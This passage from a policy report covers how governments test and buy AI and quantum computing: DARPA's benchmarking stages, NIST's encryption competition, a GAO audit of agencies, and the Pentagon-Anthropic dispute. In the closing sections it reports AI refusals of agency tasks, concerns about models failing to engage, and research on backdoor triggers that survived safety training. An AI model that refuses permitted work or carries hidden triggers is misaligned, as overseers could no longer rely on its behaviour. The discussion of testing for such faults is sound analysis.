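Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more attention and money. It could also give the centre's testers a bigger part in decisions like those made in June, since the executive order gives the NSA and White House officials larger roles than NIST.

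Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also argues that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Some secrecy is necessary when a test reveals how to attack a computer network, but AISI still published the success rates, costs and main limitations of its Zero Energy test.

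AISI also has close ties to its country's leader. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it says it has the backing of the prime minister's office. It still publishes frequently, and has released a detailed account of its own security failure. Its long-term funding commitments and large technical staff make it easier to keep a research programme going when political priorities change.

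CAISSI is moving closer to the White House without those advantages. It has little money and no permanent director, so it is poorly placed to resist pressure over what it tests or publishes. Its role is also less clear now that the administration is asking companies to hire outside auditors. Closer ties could give its testers more influence, but the risk to its independence outweighs that benefit while it publishes nothing. Congress could reduce the risk by giving CAISSI a stable budget and requiring it to publish at least a summary of each evaluation, with sensitive methods removed.

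## How do governments check, buy and prepare for quantum computers?

The US government can check quantum companies' claims unusually well. DARPA has assembled nearly 300 experts to examine designs and test hardware, and NIST led the work on encryption that should withstand a quantum attack. But most federal agencies have not made basic preparations to use that encryption. Several governments also buy early quantum computers, although today's machines are far from solving important industrial problems.

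### What DARPA wants to find out

DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether any company can build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033. A company could fail because its machine never works at the necessary size, or because the machine works but does nothing worth the cost. Two earlier programmes had studied these problems separately. According to DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024), the first programme studied what a perfect quantum computer could do that an ordinary one could not. The second, a pilot for the initiative, examined hardware designs that had received little outside scrutiny.

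DARPA generally measures the value of a computation in dollars and expects each company to explain how it would calculate that value for its machine. A quantum computer that cost $100 million a year to own and run would fall short of utility scale if its users would pay only $60 million for a year's results, however many qubits it had. The company also has to consider what ordinary computers can do. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for proposals, notes that for most suggested uses nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary methods.

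### Three stages of scrutiny

| Stage | Length | Maximum payment | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | A design for the complete machine |
| B | About 12 months | $15 million | A development plan, its risks and the prototypes that would reduce them |
| C | About 36 months, adjusted to the company | $300 million | Final designs, components and prototypes for government testing |

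Under the 2026 rules, a company applies with a short written summary. If DARPA invites a full proposal, the company gives a one-hour presentation and then answers questions for two hours.

In Stage A, the company earns up to $150,000 for an opening meeting, $500,000 for a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for a final report. Before the company finishes that report, the government team presents its own understanding of the design. The company can then see whether the team has misunderstood anything, and DARPA can see whether the company has explained its machine fully. Stoutimore (2025), in *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, lists 50 criteria for the review, in three groups: the machine's parts, how it works and how the company manages its development. They cover practical matters such as supply chains and cost as well as the physics.

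In any year of Stage C, DARPA pays no more than half of what a company spends on developing its utility-scale computer. The company therefore has to spend at least $600 million to receive the full $300 million, and other backers have to share the risk.

The maximum awards are also large compared with federal spending on quantum computing, which GAO put at about $200 million a year in March 2026. Six full Stage C awards would cost $1.8 billion over three years, or three times that annual rate. IonQ, which signed an agreement worth up to $300 million, says that all payments after the first depend on future appropriations and DARPA's funding decisions.

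### What companies show DARPA's experts

Companies give DARPA information that they would not publish. PsiQuantum, which signed a $125 million agreement in mid-2026, says it has shared its most sensitive designs, performance data and plans. Dozens of experts visited the company during 2025, where they watched live demonstrations and tested manufacturing and measurement processes. They also checked the company's estimates of how large a machine particular algorithms would need. In September 2026 Microsoft announced that DARPA would have direct access to its latest quantum system at a research centre in Maryland, according to PJ Media's *Microsoft Claims a Quantum Breakthrough That Physicists Still Debate* (2026).

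In July 2025 the test team had at least 293 experts from DARPA and 11 other organisations. Most worked part-time, and together they were equivalent to 137.5 full-time staff. That is more than the technical staff of UK AISI, which advertises just over 100. DARPA had selected 18 companies for Stage A that spring and was already examining two others in the final stage, so the team had the equivalent of about seven full-time staff for each of the 20 companies.

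The pilot's evaluators came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge national laboratories, NASA's Ames centre and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Many of these institutions do their own quantum research, which helps their staff judge other people's. In Stage A, physicists examined the critical technologies in depth, systems engineers judged whether the whole design was complete, and other specialists estimated what the machine would be worth.

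### The position in October 2026

DARPA had evaluated more than 20 organisations by October 2026, and 15 companies were still active. Google and the French company Quandela were in Stage A, and seven companies, including Quantinuum and QuEra, were in Stage B. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had just joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking* reports that DARPA expects more companies to follow.

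The stages are a poor guide to which company has the best hardware. Quantinuum and Google have published some of the strongest results in error correction, yet both are behind Microsoft and PsiQuantum in the programme. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had a head start because they were already in the pilot, which looked for neglected designs. DARPA (2025) says more than 50 government experts had been examining the two companies since 2023.

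The programme does reject or delay some companies. Of the 18 chosen for Stage A, 11 had reached Stage B by November 2025. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) does not explain why the other seven are absent, and they may not all have failed, since IonQ had bought one of them, Oxford Ionics. Atom Computing did not get past the pilot's first phase, despite having a working machine, but it applied again and has now reached Stage C.

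DARPA has become more optimistic. In 2024 its programme manager, Joe Altepeter, said the agency had initially doubted that anyone could ever build a sufficiently large fault-tolerant computer. By October 2026 DARPA thought that at least one company would probably succeed by 2033, partly because different companies face different obstacles. If each of the 15 active companies had an independent 5% chance, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would succeed. DARPA could therefore be right even if each company, taken individually, was unlikely to succeed. Collins (2026), in *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*, quotes its managing director, Micah Stoutimore, as saying it was unclear which team or teams would succeed.

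The companies also share some obstacles, which makes the calculation less reassuring. For example, if ordinary computers improve enough to do the most valuable computations cheaply, all 15 could miss the target.

### How good a customer is DARPA?

DARPA has most of what an informed customer needs. It defines the result it wants, employs or borrows people who can test for it, and pays in instalments as companies complete the work. It judges each company against published criteria instead of against its rivals, so two companies with similar designs can both advance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DARPA’s QBI Cuts Through the Quantum Hype* (2025) calls QBI a template for evaluating quantum technology, particularly when public money is at stake.

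Governments would find it harder to make the same bargain with a frontier AI company. Most specialist quantum developers have little revenue, so they value both the money and the attention. A leading AI developer would have much less reason to open its laboratories for a Stage C award, since even the largest possible award is less than a twentieth of the estimated hardware cost of xAI's Colossus supercomputer.

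The attention also creates a problem, because companies present their selection as evidence that their technology works. IBM (2026) said that reaching Stage C "validates the strength" of its path to a fault-tolerant computer, and IonQ's chief executive called it "a significant vote of confidence". Both companies have passed two demanding reviews of their designs and plans, but Stage C is when DARPA tests whether the hardware can work as planned.

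Microsoft has cited its selection by DARPA in a scientific dispute. The company is trying to build topological qubits, which should resist errors because of the way they store information. In June 2026 the physicist Henry Legg published a critique in *Nature* arguing that Microsoft's evidence rested on coding errors and a flawed procedure, according to the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026). Microsoft defended its measurements. Its head of quantum hardware, Chetan Nayak, also pointed out in a statement to Scientific American that DARPA had advanced the company after evaluating both public and private results.

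PostQuantum's *DARPA’s Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders*, by the consultant Marin Ivezic, compares this to treating admission to an exam as a pass. DARPA may have seen convincing private data, or it may have thought the physics uncertain but worth testing, since a working topological qubit could greatly reduce the number of physical qubits a computer needs. Nobody outside the programme can tell which.

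DARPA shares its findings with other parts of the US government but keeps companies' proprietary information confidential. In its answers to applicants, DARPA says it doesn't expect to stop companies from releasing their own data, so a company can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. It is reasonable for DARPA to accept secrecy in exchange for access to designs that competitors would like to copy. But each time it promotes a company, DARPA could state which claims it has and hasn't tested, without giving away any designs.

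The supply of independent experts is another constraint. An organisation that joins the test team may lose the chance to receive Stage A funding as a developer, and may have to disclose its role when it bids for other government quantum work. These rules protect the team's independence but make joining less attractive. Many leading academics also work with companies, as the Harvard physicists do with QuEra. DARPA has advertised for more evaluators and decides case by case what to do when people move between companies and test organisations.

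A less obvious risk comes from Altepeter's promise that DARPA will "become a strong advocate" for any approach that survives its checks. Other agencies need to hear about promising technology from someone who understands it. But DARPA's staff may find it harder to conclude that they were wrong about a company after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it and recommending it to the rest of government.

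### Public orders for early machines

Some governments buy small quantum computers to learn from them. In 2024 Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre and the innovation agency Innovate UK awarded seven companies contracts worth a total of £30 million to install one prototype each at the centre in Oxfordshire. The machines use several kinds of qubit, so the centre's staff can compare them and learn what each needs to keep running.

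Germany has placed larger orders through its aerospace centre, DLR, which received €740 million from the economics ministry to develop quantum computers with industry. In 2022 DLR awarded contracts worth €208.5 million for trapped-ion machines, including €67 million for the British company Universal Quantum. Developers work at DLR's sites in Hamburg and Ulm, where its researchers can watch the machines being built.

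Denmark's state investment fund and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have ordered a computer called Magne from Microsoft and Atom Computing. PostQuantum reports that the companies plan to deliver it by early 2027, with 50 logical qubits made from about 1,200 physical ones. The buyers will also need to check how often the logical qubits fail.

In June 2026, the US Energy Department launched the Quantum Genesis programme, which aims to deploy a scientifically useful fault-tolerant computer by 2028. That is five years before DARPA's date, but the target is easier because a machine can help scientists without being worth more than it costs. The department plans a competition between types of hardware, research on applications, and a shared facility that connects quantum computers to its supercomputers. In a FedScoop opinion article, *America is winning the quantum research race*, Yuval Boger of QuEra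 supports the programme and urges the department to require independent testing. QuEra could benefit from the department's spending, but it would also face the tougher testing.

The Commerce Department proposed in May 2026 to give PsiQuantum $100 million in incentives. The Australian and Queensland governments had already committed A$940 million to the company, which has still not publicly demonstrated a logical qubit. Its published results concern individual components, and the best of them exclude photon loss, one of the main difficulties in building a computer from light. The two governments could still benefit from the investment, but they committed far more than a Stage C award while PsiQuantum was still in DARPA's pilot.

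### Should governments buy before the machines are useful?

*Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the US government should become a "wise buyer" of quantum technology. CSIS notes that private investors put $2.6 billion into quantum companies in 2024, compared with $109 billion for AI in the United States. Investors hesitate because development takes a long time and future sales are uncertain. CSIS thinks guaranteed government purchases would reassure them, and wants agencies to give preference to companies that meet performance standards in DARPA's programme.

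Its model is Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government agreed to buy 455 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine before trials had finished, so manufacturers could build factories without waiting for the results. The model fits quantum computers less well than vaccines. The government knew what a vaccine had to do, drug regulators knew how to test one, and hundreds of millions of people needed it. Nobody yet knows which quantum calculation will be valuable enough to justify the cost of the machine.

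CSIS says quantum computers are showing early commercial value in particular applications. GAO is more cautious, reporting that the problems on which quantum computers beat ordinary ones are often academic and chosen to showcase the machine. Many experimental quantum computers have about 100 qubits or fewer, while simulating important chemical reactions will probably take more than 100,000. A government that spends tens of millions of dollars on a machine today is therefore buying experience, and the hardware may be out of date within a few years.

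The Energy Department could avoid much of this risk by adopting one of CSIS's proposals, a promise to buy computing time once a company has finished a suitable machine. Suppose a government buys three experimental computers for $40 million each. It spends $120 million even if none of them proves useful. If it instead promises $120 million for access to the first machine that meets a demanding specification, and there is a 50% chance that anyone will build one, its expected cost is $60 million. The company carries more of the risk, so the promise will attract investors only if they believe the government will still be able and willing to pay years later.

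Writing the specification is the hard part. If it requires only a certain number of qubits, a company could meet it with a useless machine. A better specification would require the machine to perform a real calculation within a maximum error and at a cost that ordinary computers could not match. DARPA's experts could help to write and test the specification, so CSIS is right that their work should inform later purchases.

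Making Stage C a formal route to contracts would be riskier. DARPA assesses whether a company has a plausible path to a useful machine by 2033, while a buyer needs to know whether a product will do a particular job. Companies would also have more to gain from favourable results. German banks' estimates of default risk became less accurate once capital requirements depended on them, and quantum companies might likewise design prototypes around DARPA's tests.

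The case for buying is stronger for quantum sensors than for quantum computers, since some sensors are close to practical use. An agency can flight-test a navigation sensor that works without satellite signals and compare it directly with existing equipment. CSIS recommends fixed-price contracts with separate milestones for the prototype, pilot and mass production. For computers, a few small purchases like Britain's make sense because they teach public staff to judge larger ones. CSIS also advises against backing a single type of hardware, which would be especially unwise while even DARPA cannot say which type will succeed.

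### How NIST chose the new encryption

NIST took nearly eight years to choose its first post-quantum standards through a public competition. It asked for proposals in December 2016. Cryptographers around the world submitted 82, of which 69 met the requirements, and published their methods so that others could try to break them. NIST cut the field to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, selected four algorithms in 2022, and published the first three standards in August 2024. One standard lets two parties agree on a secret key. The other two are for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software.

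Public attacks exposed flaws in two candidates that had survived years of review. Early in 2022, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. A shorter or private process might well have approved Rainbow or SIKE.

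Outside researchers did much of the work of finding flaws in the candidate algorithms without payment, because breaking a well-known candidate makes a cryptographer's reputation. NIST's own cryptographers had to understand the attacks, decide which ones mattered, and compare the surviving algorithms' security, speed and size. NIST is a good example of an agency that uses outside expertise well because it has enough of its own.

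DARPA could not simply copy this openness, because a company's chip design loses commercial value if competitors can study it, and testing a quantum processor requires access to the machine. By contrast, a good encryption method stays secure when everyone knows how it works, and cryptographers can try to break it with an ordinary computer.

### What GAO found in 24 agencies

After a standard is published, agencies still have to replace their old encryption. In October 2026 GAO released an audit of how 24 large federal agencies were preparing for the change. It checked whether they had listed their vulnerable systems, estimated the cost of replacing the encryption and tested the new methods. None had fully done all three. The detailed counts come from MeriTalk's account of the audit.

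| Preparation | Result |
|---|---|
| Inventory of systems with vulnerable encryption | 1 agency met the requirements, 22 left out priority systems, 1 had no inventory |
| Expertise in cryptography and inventories | 18 agencies lacked it and had no plan to close the gap |
| Documented process for maintaining the inventory | 23 agencies lacked one |
| Automated tools for finding and checking encryption | 5 agencies used them, 19 did not |
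| Estimate of the transition's cost | 21 agencies had estimates that they knew were not fully accurate, 3 had none |
| Testing of post-quantum encryption | 1 agency had looked for suitable products, none had tested any |

Encryption is hard to inventory because it is hidden throughout modern computer systems. It can be in web servers, identity cards, software updates and equipment whose manufacturer has never listed the algorithms inside. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that one department had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems. An inventory also goes out of date whenever someone adds a device or changes the software, so the lack of a process for updating inventories at 23 agencies is nearly as serious as the gaps in the lists.

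The White House estimates that the transition will cost $7.1 billion from 2025 to 2035. This figure is uncertain for the same reasons, since it relies on the agencies' own assessments. A significant part of the money would replace old systems that cannot run the new encryption, and agencies would eventually have to replace many of those anyway. The extra cost of quantum preparation could therefore be well below $7.1 billion, unless the agencies find many more vulnerable systems when they search more thoroughly.

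The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, so some agencies may have made progress since. GAO finished a confidential version in September 2025 and then spent a year preparing a public one. In June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to write migration plans by the end of October, starting with their most critical systems. An agency can hire a contractor to write its plan, but the 18 agencies that lack expertise will have trouble telling whether the contractor has missed anything.

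### Deadlines and data that must stay secret

The Vanguard USA lists several deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant algorithms. New commercial products for national security systems must support these algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older equipment that cannot run them. The Defense Department plans to convert its high-impact systems by 2030 and the rest of its forces by 2031. A White House directive of June 2026 sets deadlines of the end of 2030 and the end of 2031 for high-value federal systems. The AI companies' findings of December 2026 have made the change more urgent.

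Meeting a 2031 deadline may still be too late to protect some information. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed that an organisation has a problem if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to change its encryption, exceed the years until someone can break the old encryption. GAO cites predictions that a quantum computer able to break that encryption could appear in 10 to 20 years. Suppose one appears in 2036 and an agency finishes changing its encryption in 2031. If the agency's records must stay secret for 10 years, an adversary who copied the records it sent from 2027 to 2031 could read them while they were still sensitive.

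DARPA's work could give agencies some warning of a quantum computer that can break encryption. GAO expects developers to build a scientifically or industrially useful quantum computer first, so testing such machines could help officials predict when one that can break encryption will follow. If DARPA found that a company was ahead of schedule, the White House could bring the deadlines forward. The agencies would then need staff who could act on the warning.

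### Why expertise stays in a few offices

DARPA and NIST could each gather specialists around one technical problem. The 24 agencies in GAO's audit do work such as paying benefits, managing land and collecting taxes, and encryption is a small part of running the computers that support it. An official who replaces encryption that still works gets little credit for preventing a theft that might happen in the 2030s, but will hear complaints at once if the replacement stops a payment system.

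NIST had to choose the algorithms only once, and every agency can now use them. But each agency has to make its own inventory, because NIST's cryptographers do not know, for example, which old databases at the housing department exchange records with which state governments.

Poor coordination has made this harder. Nextgov's *National Cyber Director should lead quantum cyber preparations, GAO says* (2025) reports that the federal strategy documents together do not fully address the threat or make clear which body should do what. Officials at 15 agencies told GAO that it was too early for automated tools, or that they were waiting for the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to identify suitable ones. GAO also found that the national strategy for developing quantum computers has no performance measures and doesn't describe each agency's role.

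A central team could fill part of the gap. Three specialists for each of the 18 agencies would come to 54 people, fewer than a fifth of the number on DARPA's test team. They would need to know how organisations use encryption, which products support the new standards and how to test a replacement before switching off the old system, but not how to design algorithms or how qubits work physically. The supervisors who went to Dallas in 1986 showed that borrowed experts can be useful within weeks, even in unfamiliar places.

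That campaign lasted six weeks, while replacing the government's encryption will take years. A visiting team could teach an agency how to search its systems and check what contractors deliver. The department with 4 million devices would still need its own staff to decide which devices handle records that must stay secret, and to keep the inventory accurate after the team left.

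## What does it take to buy AI well?

An agency that buys AI well can describe the job it needs done, test products on that job and stop using a supplier without interrupting its own work. US rules call for most of this, but auditors keep finding that governments lack the skills to do it. Skill also helps less when few companies sell what a government wants. In 2026 the Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and the dispute went to two courts.

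### Stating the need and testing the products

Suppose a benefits agency wants AI to summarise disability claimants' medical files so that officials can decide claims faster. It first has to define a good summary. Staff who know the work would say that leaving out a diagnosis is far worse than clumsy wording, and they would measure how often human readers leave one out today. They might also find that better search software would be enough. If the agency just asks for "an AI assistant", the seller can supply what it already has and choose its own measure of success.

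The agency then has to test rival models on its own old files, which the sellers must not see beforehand, and it needs some statistics to interpret the results. Suppose model A misses a diagnosis in 8 of 200 files and model B in 12 of 200. Model A has a third fewer misses, but two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. If the agency tested each model on 2,000 files and found 80 and 120 misses, equally good models would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A buyer who doesn't know this may pay extra for a difference that doesn't exist, and a seller can cite whichever small trial makes its product look best.

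Testing on real tasks also shows what a model will refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and that nothing suggests the CDC was unhappy with the result. A trial with the agency's own questions would probably have revealed the refusals before anyone relied on the product.

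### Terms on data, price and model changes

The benefits agency's staff will correct thousands of faulty summaries, and those corrections could help train a better model. If the contract doesn't cover them, the seller may get data that its rivals lack. The agency should keep the corrections, its instructions to the model and its test results, because it would need all three to set up a replacement.

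Many suppliers charge by the token, so the buyer has to know how many tokens a job uses. At $2 per million tokens, a file that takes 100,000 tokens to summarize costs 20 cents, and a million files cost $200,000. If the supplier introduces a version that takes more intermediate steps and uses four times as many tokens, the bill rises to $800,000 at the same advertised price. A limit on the price per finished summary would put that risk on the supplier.

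The agency also needs notice before the seller replaces the model, and enough time to repeat its tests while it still has the old version. The Pentagon has a strong arrangement for this. According to the court's order, a Claude model on its systems stays the same until a new one replaces it entirely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests.

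For civilian agencies, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that records each model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update changed a model enough to effectively amend the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. This would protect claimants from facing a stricter standard because a supplier had released a new version. The agency would also have to recognise which updates matter, which is hard to tell from the seller's release notes.

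### Monitoring use and leaving the supplier

After the purchase, someone has to compare a random sample of summaries with the original files. If model A usually misses a diagnosis in 4% of files, checking 300 a month should turn up about 12 misses, and a rise to 24 would be a clear warning. With 30 checks a month, the same decline would raise the count from about one to two or three, and nobody would notice. Sellers can report how many people use a product, but rising use is weak evidence that the summaries are right. On classified systems, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so only the buyer can check quality.

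On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which tested how ready they were to leave a supplier. The personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. On 2 March the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which agencies should do before they buy. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using the products. Trade associations told a court that contractors were also struggling, because Anthropic's models had helped produce work that was already part of what they sold to the government.

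An agency can therefore give up a chat assistant easily, but not a model built into other software. The benefits agency could prepare to switch suppliers by keeping its files in a standard format and running a second supplier's model on a small share of them. This costs money every year and has no visible benefit until the agency has to switch or wants to convince the seller that it could.

### The US rules

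The White House budget office issued the main federal rules on AI use and purchasing in two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and replaced a Biden-era memorandum, as JD Supra notes. M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) traces M-25-22 to a Trump order to revise the earlier buying rules.

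M-25-21 sets its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 reported uses as high-impact, according to Caputo. The disability summaries would probably qualify. Agencies must provide human oversight of these systems, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and stop or pause any use that does not meet the requirements, according to National Law Review. An agency can waive the requirements but must publish the waiver and its reasons. The 24 largest agencies also had to publish AI strategies within 180 days, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

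In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities" quickly and at reasonable cost. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes the memorandum's requirements for every stage from market research to the end of the contract, including performance monitoring, intellectual property and protection against lock-in. Suppliers may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its explicit consent. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies began from October 2025. It exempts national security systems, so it did not govern the military uses that the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed.

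The government has since added political and commercial conditions. In December 2025 the budget office issued memo M-26-04 to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy language models must now require suppliers to follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and must ask for basic documents such as the supplier's usage policy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, proposed a standard clause that would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose.

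These rules cover the right stages, but an agency can satisfy many of them on paper. A contract can require performance monitoring even if nobody at the agency knows how large a sample to check. The rules also aim to make purchasing faster. When the White House (2025) announced the April memoranda, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed "outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in adopting AI. Slow purchasing is a problem when products change every few months, but faster purchasing leaves less time to test each product, which makes staff who can do that testing more important.

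### Central buying and one-dollar AI

In 2025, GSA negotiated low prices for AI under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1 for a year, Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. GSA also opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies.

Central buying lets one skilled team negotiate data terms for agencies that could never employ such a team themselves, and a shared platform makes rival models easier to compare. But central buying also concentrates decisions. On the day of Trump's order, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, regardless of each agency's experience with them.

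The low prices also risk making an agency dependent on one supplier. No company covers its costs at $1, so the seller must expect some other gain, such as later sales, influence or a reputation as a government supplier. Suppose the benefits agency gets a product almost free for a year, while a rival charges $3 million a year. By the end of that year, staff have built their work around the free product, and switching would cost $3 million. Spread over a three-year contract, that adds $1 million a year to the rival's price, so the supplier can charge up to $4 million a year before the rival becomes cheaper. At that price, the agency pays back over three years the $3 million it saved in the first. The supplier can do the same at the next renewal.

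If the agency had kept its switching cost down to $600,000, the supplier could have added only $200,000 a year to its price, and the free year would have been a bargain. An introductory offer is therefore worth accepting if the buyer uses the free period to test rivals and keep its work portable. The buyer should also agree the renewal price at the start, while the seller still wants the business.

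### What auditors found

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) reported in January 2025 on how government deals with technology suppliers. Government spends at least £14 billion a year on digital purchases. About 6,000 people work in its commercial profession, but the central digital office had only about 15 people working on digital purchasing. Large programmes the NAO reviewed ran a combined 29 years late and £3 billion over budget. The NAO criticised departments for signing contracts before they understood the technical work well enough, which leaves suppliers to discover the difficulties later and charge for them.

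These figures cover all digital technology, and many of the worst programmes began long before current AI. But the skills problem extends to AI. In an NAO survey of 87 public bodies published in 2024, 70% said difficulty attracting and keeping people with AI skills was a barrier to using AI.

GAO has reported similar weaknesses in the United States. In June 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That December it found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its own AI workforce, which meant the department could not say how many skilled buyers it lacked. In January 2026 GAO reviewed AI purchases by the Pentagon, the homeland security and veterans departments, and GSA. It recommended that all four systematically collect lessons from their purchases and share them with later buyers.

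Agencies' demand for AI has grown much faster than the guidance available to them. At 11 agencies GAO studied, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Since then, the government has lost many of its IT staff. None of the audits compares AI contracts run by skilled and unskilled teams, so the evidence that competent buyers get better results still comes from other kinds of purchases.

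### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each wanted

The Pentagon was at first a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a less restricted version for national security work. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's usage policy barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

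In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer too little protection. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military operations, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

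Both positions have some merit. A commander cannot wait for a company's permission during an attack, and voters did not choose Amodei. But the engineers who test a model may know better than its buyer where it fails, and surveillance law changes slowly. The contract also affected citizens who had no part in the negotiations, since it would help determine how the government could watch them.

### The sanctions

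On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it didn't, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

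The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

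Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. The two courts reached different results, largely because they were applying different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
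| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, wider sanctions blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's case weak and ruled that the sanctions were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than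 any other "black box" model.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a department faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court took a similar view. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that only its actions mattered.

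### Could testing have answered the Pentagon's fear?

The courts' accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile than their conclusions, because Anthropic cannot alter an installed model but could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The evidence appears to come from the CDC episode, which involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov.

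The Pentagon could have given each new version of Claude Gov a large set of realistic military tasks and counted the refusals. It already tested every model before using it, and Lin noted that nothing in the government's record explained why those tests would be insufficient. This method would easily find ordinary refusals, but a deliberately hidden fault would be much harder to detect because it might appear only in response to a rare trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models with hidden triggers and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them. The fault the Pentagon feared was therefore technically possible, but the Pentagon would need to run the same test on every supplier's models, including those from suppliers that agreed to its terms.

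### Where the case stands

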